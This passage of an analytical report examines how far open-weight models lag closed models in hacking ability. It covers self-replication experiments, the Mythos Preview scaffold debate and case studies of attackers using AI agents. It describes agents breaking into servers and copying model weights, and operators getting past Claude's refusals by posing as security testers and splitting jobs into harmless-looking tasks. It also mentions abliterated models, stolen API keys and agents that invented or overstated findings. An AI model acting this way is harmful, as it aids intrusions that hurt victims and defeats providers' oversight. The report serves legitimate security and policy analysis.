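This evidence is not enough to quantify how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other fields, and a test score is weak evidence of whether somebody could do the work in a laboratory.

### Self-replication by small open-weight models

On one difficult agent task, some small open-weight models came surprisingly close to matching closed ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could, without human help, break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a language model there. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

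| Model | Weights | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
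| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre chip, equalled GPT-5.4's success rate, but there were so few runs that either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. The Qwen models worked in public coding scaffolds and handed the copying to a sub-agent, while the closed models worked alone in a scaffold that Air and colleagues wrote. The closed models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead, so "self-replication" describes only what the Qwen models did. The targets were easy, with one flaw each and no defences.

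GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so only 15% of all its runs succeeded. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused even more often, in 77 of 124 runs. But Qwen's weights are open, so its users, unlike GPT-5.4's customers, can train it to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The comparison between successive Claude models is cleaner because the scaffold stayed the same. The success rate rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which came out three months later. No two of the Qwen models differed by as much.

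### How to calculate a lag

To turn scores like these into months, an analyst takes an open-weight model with score S and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines

lag = D − T(S)

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model reached S. On a graph of the best score so far against time, with one curve for each kind of model, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves.

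The gap in scores can be large even when the lag in time is short. In the self-replication study, the first closed model to reach Qwen3.6-27B's 33% was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The study came out on May 7, so Qwen's lag was about three months at most. But Opus 4.6 had scored 81%, so an attacker with Qwen was still much worse off. The same is true on general benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 was released, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

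The lag also depends on what counts as matching. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and K3 completed it three months later, in July. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs in April and averaged 22 steps. K3 completed one run and averaged 17 steps, so it had not yet caught up by either measure. The standard to match also rose a few weeks after the April test, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs in an AISI retest.

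*How far behind are open models?* points out that the method tends to make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck. The lag is also hard to date. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but an analyst could assign this lag to September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, or to January 2025, when R1 did. The lag behind today's best closed models is unknown until an open model matches them.

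Different tests give noticeably different figures for the lag. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* recalculated it using Epoch AI's general index instead of Artificial Analysis's, and the curve looked different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds separate estimates for hacking and for visual reasoning, which it tests with photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
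| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's range, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | about 7 months |

Estimates of the lag are mostly longer for hacking than for general ability, and the lag is longer on the range than on the short tasks. In a long attack, a model's small weaknesses lower its chance of success at each step, and these losses compound, as the q^32 calculation illustrates. Developers also choose what to train for, and one that wants to sell a coding assistant has more reason to work on popular coding benchmarks than on network attacks or furniture. A 4-month lag on a general index could therefore overstate the time defenders have in one field and understate it in another.

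### One generation at the frontier

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much can change in that time. By late 2026 AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had gone through a security design review. It has no deliberately planted attack route, so the agent has to find one that the designers didn't know about.

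AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both of its successors succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

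Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that favoured the models: AISI tested with safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start. These conditions alone probably don't explain the result, given GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. But a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards, and a real company might notice the intruder within five hours.

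Shorter tests showed little of the change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, against 51%. It failed to attack fully hardened targets. A test can't separate models that all score near 100%, so an open-weight model that catches up on that test may still be a generation behind. ExploitBench has now reached that point too. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 32% for K3.

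AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model. Since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, K3 would probably fail too.

### What a constant lag means for the number of actors

If F(t) is the best closed model's ability at time t and the lag is always L months, then the best open-weight model's ability is

O(t) = F(t − L)

The open-weight model reaches each level L months after the closed model does, and never catches up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag means that the frontier model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the open-weight model can. If the frontier model can manage eight-hour tasks today, an open-weight model will manage them in six months, when frontier models will be managing tasks of about 19 hours.

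AISI found that open-weight models' lag was shrinking, while *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that found the gap with American models growing. The two bodies used different tests, and CAISI's covered five fields, so their results might simply conflict. But both could be right if frontier models are improving faster than before, because a shorter lag can then leave a wider gap. A six-month lag with a doubling time of eight months, AISI's estimate in November 2025, puts the frontier 1.7 times ahead. A five-month lag with a doubling time of 4.7 months puts it 2.1 times ahead.

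The gap matters to a company choosing which model to buy, but the lag matters more for how many people could build a dangerous agent, because a given harm requires a fixed level of ability. If K3 can break into a small business's network, the business is no safer just because GPT-6.2 Astra can break into better-defended networks. Once an open-weight model reaches the level a harm requires, providers can no longer contain that harm with safeguards or approval lists.

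AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in late September 2026. If Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive around April 2027.

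That date is an extrapolation, and the actual date could be earlier or later. AISI cautions that its July figures don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps at the frontier. Those developers might take longer, or decide not to publish the weights of a model that can do what GPT-6 Astra did, though the weights of such a model would be available if even one developer published them.

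## Attempts to match a frontier model with small models and a better scaffold

If a good scaffold can make an older model as dangerous as a frontier model, an attacker doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Most of the experiments described earlier used general-purpose scaffolds on ordinary coding tasks. Scaffolds can help more in security work, because specialists can write their knowledge of typical flaws into them. In April 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the clearest public test of whether such a scaffold can replace a frontier model.

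### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and declined to release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks when a user told it to. Much of the later argument concerned two flaws it found in free operating systems. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD let an outsider take full control of a server, and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD let an outsider crash the machine.

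Anthropic's scaffold was simple. It put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Claude Code there, and gave the model a prompt of about one paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

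Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding security flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. The new model could do both, even for people without those skills. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody trained the model specifically for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

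Anthropic gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to the model, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Outsiders couldn't check most of the claims, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping their details secret. The case for restricting the model assumed that it was hard to replace. If a cheap model in a good scaffold could do the same work, the restriction would mainly hold back defenders.

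### Small models given the right code

AISLE, a small security company in Prague, published the best-known reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, isolated the function that contained each flaw and showed it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. The prompts supplied context, and some hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. Each model answered directly, with no tools and no way to run the code.

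All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully and Moonshot's Kimi K2 explained part of it, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the faulty code as sound.

After a reader pointed out that a model that calls everything faulty would also find every flaw, Fort gave seven of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, in most cases three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. The other six each reported a flaw at least once, and 13 of the 19 total answers were false alarms.

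False alarms matter a great deal in a large codebase, where nearly all the code is sound. The share of alarms that are real is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the share of functions that contain a flaw, s is the share of faulty functions the model flags, and f is the share of sound functions it flags. Suppose one function in a thousand is faulty and the model catches them all. If it also flags sound functions as often as these models flagged the corrected one, only about one alarm in 700 is real. Corrected code looks a lot like faulty code, so f should be lower elsewhere, but even at 5% only one alarm in 51 would be real.

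Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting advantage comes from the scaffold and the expertise behind it. He thinks the false alarms support this view, because a good scaffold would filter them out. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers agree. Fort acknowledges that the models would do no better, and probably worse, if they had to search a whole codebase without hints.

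Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models with less help ten days after the announcement. Semgrep sells a code scanner, so it has its own commercial interest. It gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct account. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function as the main problem in two of its eight attempts.

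The results improved a lot when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini then recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw all eight times, although Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw only one time in eight. Semgrep's write-up doesn't describe any tools the models could use. Mythos Preview could run the software to test for suspected flaws, so if the other models couldn't, the comparison was unfair to them.

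The two companies' results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. In both tests, ordinary models did far better once someone had found the few relevant lines of code for them. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, which a scaffold can do. Fort's first study did not show whether a scaffold could find the relevant lines without being given their location.

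### An automated search of the FreeBSD kernel

Fort then automated the search with nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines described in *System Over Model*. It sends every file in a codebase through three stages. First, a cheap model writes a security briefing on the file. A second call then looks for flaws, using prompts that contain examples of common types. Finally, several more rounds try to reject false alarms. The program has no agent loop and can't run the code it examines. Its only tool is a text search of the codebase.

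Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models ran three times each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the corrected file, they wrongly reported it in only one of 18. The smaller gpt-oss model had raised a false alarm every time in the first study, but raised none inside the scanner. The scanner's false-alarm counts exclude any false reports of other flaws in the file.

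The scanner then spent ten hours on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidate bugs passed its filters. AISLE used coding assistants and human reviewers to check the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began to fix it, and the project's security team started investigating another that was about 26 years old. Model use for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total, not counting the reviewers' time.

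These new finds are better evidence than the rediscovery, since nobody had told the scanner what to look for. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, also ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result, so a single scan with a small model may not be very reliable.

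Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of Anthropic's two examples. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

AISLE's commercial system does considerably better. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (June) lists three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic. OpenSSL's April release credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of those five. But public tallies exclude the thousands of flaws Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed, and they don't show how much effort each company spent on each program.

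Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE combines proprietary models with open-weight models it has fine-tuned on its own security expertise. Part of what Fort calls the system is therefore in the models' weights, so AISLE's advantage does not come from scaffolding alone.

### Searching, detecting and checking

Finding and exploiting a flaw takes four stages: searching for code worth examining, detecting a flaw, checking that it is real, and building a working attack. A scaffold helps much more with some stages than with others.

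For searching, the evidence favours the scaffold. A program can send every file to a cheap model, so good judgement about where to look matters less. Even Anthropic used its scaffold to spread copies of Mythos Preview across the files.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) supports this with a test on four codebases containing 144 known flaws of one type, where a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. The best model with a specialised scaffold found 72.2% of the flaws, while the best model with a standard prompt found 38.2%. The test measures searching and detecting together, and one of the scaffolds is Semgrep's own product.

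Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, while Kimi K3 found 24.4%. Semgrep could run Mythos only in Anthropic's security scaffold, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and graded its results by a different method. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that K3 is the better model, but it suggests that a frontier model can miss many flaws in an unsuitable scaffold.

Detection depends more on the model, at least for subtle flaws. Every small model recognised the FreeBSD flaw when given the right function, but few could explain the OpenBSD one. The security company XBOW runs different models in the same scaffold, which gives a cleaner comparison. XBOW reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known flaws in its tests, Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). A model had to demonstrate a flaw to get credit, so these rates reflect checking as well as detection.

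XBOW also had early access to Mythos Preview. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. If both posts used the same tests, Mythos Preview missed about 10% of flaws, roughly the same as GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. Mythos Preview needed fewer tokens to find a flaw, but it was expensive, and XBOW got more accuracy for the same money by running another model for longer.

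Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also doubts that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, a minor one.

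Checking suspected flaws depends on both the model and the scaffold. AISLE's filters removed most false reports of the FreeBSD flaw without a stronger model. XBOW found that removing access to the running website, which the scaffold provides, hurt performance more than removing the source code, even when the flaw was visible in the code. But a strong model can check a suspected flaw by building an attack and seeing whether it works. Semgrep's founder argues in *Mythos* (2026) that this is why the model's skill at building attacks also made its reports more reliable. Epoch AI agrees that the model raised fewer false alarms.

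A stronger model doesn't always have better judgement. XBOW asked several models whether particular commands would be safe to run against a customer's website. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2%, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku.

### Building a working attack

The model matters most in the last stage. The table shows how many working attacks three models built in three tests.

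| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test, several hundred attempts | 2 | Not tested | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 15 | 120 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws, common scaffold | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences. *ExploitGym* covers many kinds of software, and its main test also has some protections switched off. Both Claude models ran in Claude Code on ExploitGym, so the rise from 15 to 157 came from the model. GPT-5.5 wasn't far behind Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview looks less exceptional there than on ExploitBench.

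ExploitBench leaves the browser engine's defences on, and Kimi K3 later gained full control of none of its 41 targets. It is also the best of these tests for separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested each model in a common scaffold with 300 steps, then again with coaching along the way, and also tried models in their developers' own scaffolds. Moving GPT-5.5 from the common scaffold to OpenAI's raised the number of targets it fully controlled from zero to one. Mythos Preview fully controlled 18 in the common scaffold. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives later totals of two for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Mythos Preview with occasional coaching.

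A simple calculation shows why one weak stage can hold back the whole attack. If an agent has to succeed at all four stages, its overall chance of success is

P = P_search × P_detect × P_check × P_build

If the first three probabilities are each 50% and the last is 1%, P is about 0.13%. A scaffold that made the first three stages perfect would raise P only to 1%. A model that raised only the last probability, to 50%, would raise P to about 6%.

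Fort's studies don't contradict this. He described the FreeBSD system's defences to the small models and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used, and he didn't test whether their plans worked. He has since written that AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos at building attacks.

None of these tests gave a small model a scaffold that specialists had written for building attacks, and such a scaffold might help. The closest evidence is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking, in which extra training and a more elaborate scaffold achieved little. Software with fewer defences takes less skill to attack, and Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, thinks public models can probably already carry out complete attacks on it.

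Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Another frontier model soon closed the gap, rather than a small model in a better scaffold. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own comparison, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview.

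### Expert knowledge in a shared scaffold

AISLE published nano-analyzer for anyone to use. Its prompts contain some of what a specialist knows about finding flaws, so users don't need that knowledge themselves to benefit from it. As with an open-weight model, specialists do the work once and everyone who downloads the program gets the result.

The scarcest skill still limits how many people can do harm. A shared scanner lets many more people search for flaws, but if only 50 would-be attackers can turn a flaw into a working attack, at most 50 can both find and exploit one on their own. AISLE's scan also left 30 to 40 candidates that needed careful review, so a novice would still have trouble telling which were worth pursuing.

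A model that can build attacks removes that limit. Anthropic's engineers needed neither security training nor an expert's scaffold, because Mythos Preview supplied the skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., May 2026) predicted that models at its level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that building attacks would then take far less expertise. If one of those models is open-weight, a user could combine it with a free scanner and need little expertise for any of the four stages.

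Expertise in designing the scaffold may also become easier to get. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a frontier model wrote the prompts for a code review without receiving the source code, and a local model carried out the review. A provider monitoring that exchange would see someone planning a defensive review, but little evidence of whose software it was.

Until models that can build attacks are widely available, a shared scanner probably helps defenders more than attackers. A defender who finds a real flaw can fix it without knowing how to exploit it, but an attacker still has to build the attack. Attackers also often don't need the scanner, because developers reveal flaws when they publish fixes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working attacks from a flaw's public identifier and the published fix, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anyone who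 is slow to install updates is exposed to such attacks, even if the software's developers have scanned their code thoroughly.

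## Attacks carried out with agents built on existing models

Real attackers face problems that most security tests leave out. Their model may refuse their requests, its provider may close their account, and they may not be able to afford the hardware for a better one. In 2025 and 2026, investigators obtained detailed records of several agents that hackers had built on existing models. These records give some idea of where each hacker got the model and the scaffold, and what obstacles they faced.

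### BOSSAI

One of the fullest records comes from an attacker's own server, which held more than 90,000 files, including stolen data, hacking tools, the attacker's command history and his agents' conversations. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, traces the server to one person in Taiwan who ran twelve agents. Some built and maintained his infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked.

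The attacker used open-source platforms for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that organisations commission to check their own defences. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents did not communicate with each other, so the attacker copied one agent's output and pasted it into another by hand. Acronis nonetheless calls the result a mesh of agents working together.

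Commercial models helped him set up the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused when he didn't provide it. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures on computer-crime law. For nearly all of his attacks, he therefore used local hardware to run "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their refusals.

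Acronis found that these models were less effective and that the attacker was short of computing power to run them. The agents invented findings and produced more output than one person could handle. He had told them not to bother him, so they also made choices he might not have made, such as skipping a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

He aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in at least eleven countries. They collected data or got into systems at about ten of these, or at most 5%, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. In Thailand he selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. The most serious confirmed theft was of emergency dispatch records covering seven Taipei districts, including the times and street-level locations of incidents. The agents also found a fire-department platform that exposed patients' heart readings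 and ambulance video from 2018. The Hacker News notes that Acronis mentions the theft of medical data in its summary but describes only exposure in its detailed account of that platform.

This attacker could get much of a scaffold for free, but he had more trouble finding a capable model that would do the work. Kimi K3 attempted every attack that the British and American institutes set it, so some strong open-weight models were probably less likely to refuse than the ones he tried. But running K3 privately means renting a server for about $1,500 a day. The commercial models' refusals and the cost of hardware seem to have limited him together.

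Acronis could not observe what the same agents would have done with a stronger, equally compliant model. A stronger model would have made little difference against some of the targets, since the patient platform required no login and one technology vendor's database still had its default password. It would have helped more against organisations with better defences.

### GTG-1002 and Claude Code

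A state-sponsored group used a commercial model to carry out a cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. By the time Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, the group had targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

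The group's scaffold combined Claude Code, mostly open-source security tools, and a program the group wrote to connect them. Claude divided each attack into small jobs for sub-agents, while the group's program tracked progress and carried information from one session to the next. Anthropic notes that the custom programming was for integration and added no new hacking techniques.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and by giving each sub-agent a job that looked harmless by itself. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

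Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in that needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. At four hours of Claude's work and ten minutes of a person's time per attack, one person could supervise about 24 such attacks at once. A state could have hired more hackers instead, but a small group that can't do that gains a great deal from the same ratio.

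Unreliable results reduced the gain from using an agent. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. In 2025, Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 broke into a larger share of its targets than BOSSAI did, possibly more than 10%, and its targets were probably better defended. It also had professional operators, state backing and a far better model, and it is impossible to tell from these two cases how much each advantage helped. It is also unclear why Claude cooperated with GTG-1002 when commercial models refused the BOSSAI operator. Developers had had another year to strengthen their models' refusals by the time of the BOSSAI attacks, but the operator may instead have lied less convincingly.

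Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust because Anthropic's 2025 report names no victims and lists no technical traces that another investigator could look for.

### Espionage with custom scaffolds

By September 2026, Anthropic had found other attackers working much as GTG-1002 had. Its report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 describes spies, extortionists and a political activist, and this time it includes technical traces. All of them used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos' ability to do harmful work. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or some attackers may have escaped notice.

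One group, GTG-20006, matches public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. It planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group wrote its own workflows for Claude Code, and people intervened mainly to refine them. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders usually slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation made that less effective.

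GTG-20006 stole mail from at least eight organisations, the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A person still chose each target. Anthropic stresses that autonomy and harm are separate, because a human directed every step of several of the worst break-ins in its report.

The second espionage group, GTG-10007, was less obviously well resourced. Its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates in a university school of computing. The group targeted about 50 organisations, extracted student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

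They also ran a research program that searched security products and network devices day and night for unknown flaws. One of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group confirmed several in its own laboratory and built working attacks for several families of devices.

This complicates the evidence from ExploitBench and similar tests, in which only the most capable models could reliably build attacks on well-defended browsers. GTG-10007 did not have Mythos or Fable, but it was patient and had a collection of notes on earlier flaws and a scaffold that kept revising an attack until it worked. Network devices may also be easier to attack than a modern browser. The case suggests that skilled people with a good scaffold can build some attacks with an ordinary commercial model. It is weaker evidence about small open-weight models, because even the older Claude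 models were strong.

### Stolen access to closed models

A provider can ban an attacker's account, but several of these groups worked through other people's accounts. Customers who use a model through an API identify themselves with a secret key, and some accidentally leave the key in public code or in an app. Anyone who finds it can send requests at the customer's expense. The provider then sees traffic that seems to come from a legitimate business, and banning the account hurts the victim as well.

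Acting alone, a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records covering people's political opinions from a single campaign platform. The activist combined this data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a dark web search service where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

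Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it, found AI keys inside the networks they broke into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their thefts were the largest in the report:

- One operation took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
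- Another broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- In about 34 hours, agents doing nearly all the work collected login tokens for more than 40 companies.

The collective had carried out large thefts before, so the attacks can't be attributed entirely to AI, but they were fast. In one case, the collective went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

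A stolen key doesn't remove a model's refusals, and the provider can still examine the traffic. But being caught matters much less to an attacker with a supply of keys, who can move to the next one, much as someone using open-weight models can move to another host. There is also a market in stolen access. One group, GTG-50021, offered cheap Claude access, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

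Stolen keys give access only to the models that the victim was allowed to use. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist, obtained keys for several providers' models from an AI company, then targeted about thirty other AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Although the attacker already had a working agent, they evidently thought a better model was worth considerable effort.

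### How much skill the builders had

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that intent now separates criminals from state groups more than ability does. Its own cases support only part of this, because several of the attackers could do more with agents but don't look like beginners. GTG-20006 appears to be a professional intelligence operation, and ShinyHunters was already notorious. One of the two students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The activist wrote a custom scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

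In at least one case, a novice used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to breach 14 companies, which is more direct evidence that agents can make up for an attacker's lack of skill.

Free scaffolds reduce how much attackers have to build themselves. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself a year earlier. Google has seen a customised version of PentAGI used to scan organisations across Asia, and another framework, CAIRN, used in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives defenders advice on a third framework, ARTEX. These frameworks exist for legitimate testing, so their developers have good reasons to keep publishing them.

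Writing a new scaffold can also be quick. In a case Google investigated, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run an automated password-theft campaign. The whole job took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials, ITPro reports. The agents ran on cloud infrastructure that the attacker had taken over from another organisation, so the attacker didn't pay for the computing power.

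Attackers can build agents on non-American models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described an attack agent built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

### Attacks without a person in the loop

People made some of the important decisions in all the operations Anthropic described. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a system that apparently needed no human involvement once it was running. Google's analysts named it exploit_agent and attribute it to Russian-speaking hackers, partly because the code contains comments in Russian. The analysts have not linked it to a particular group or state.

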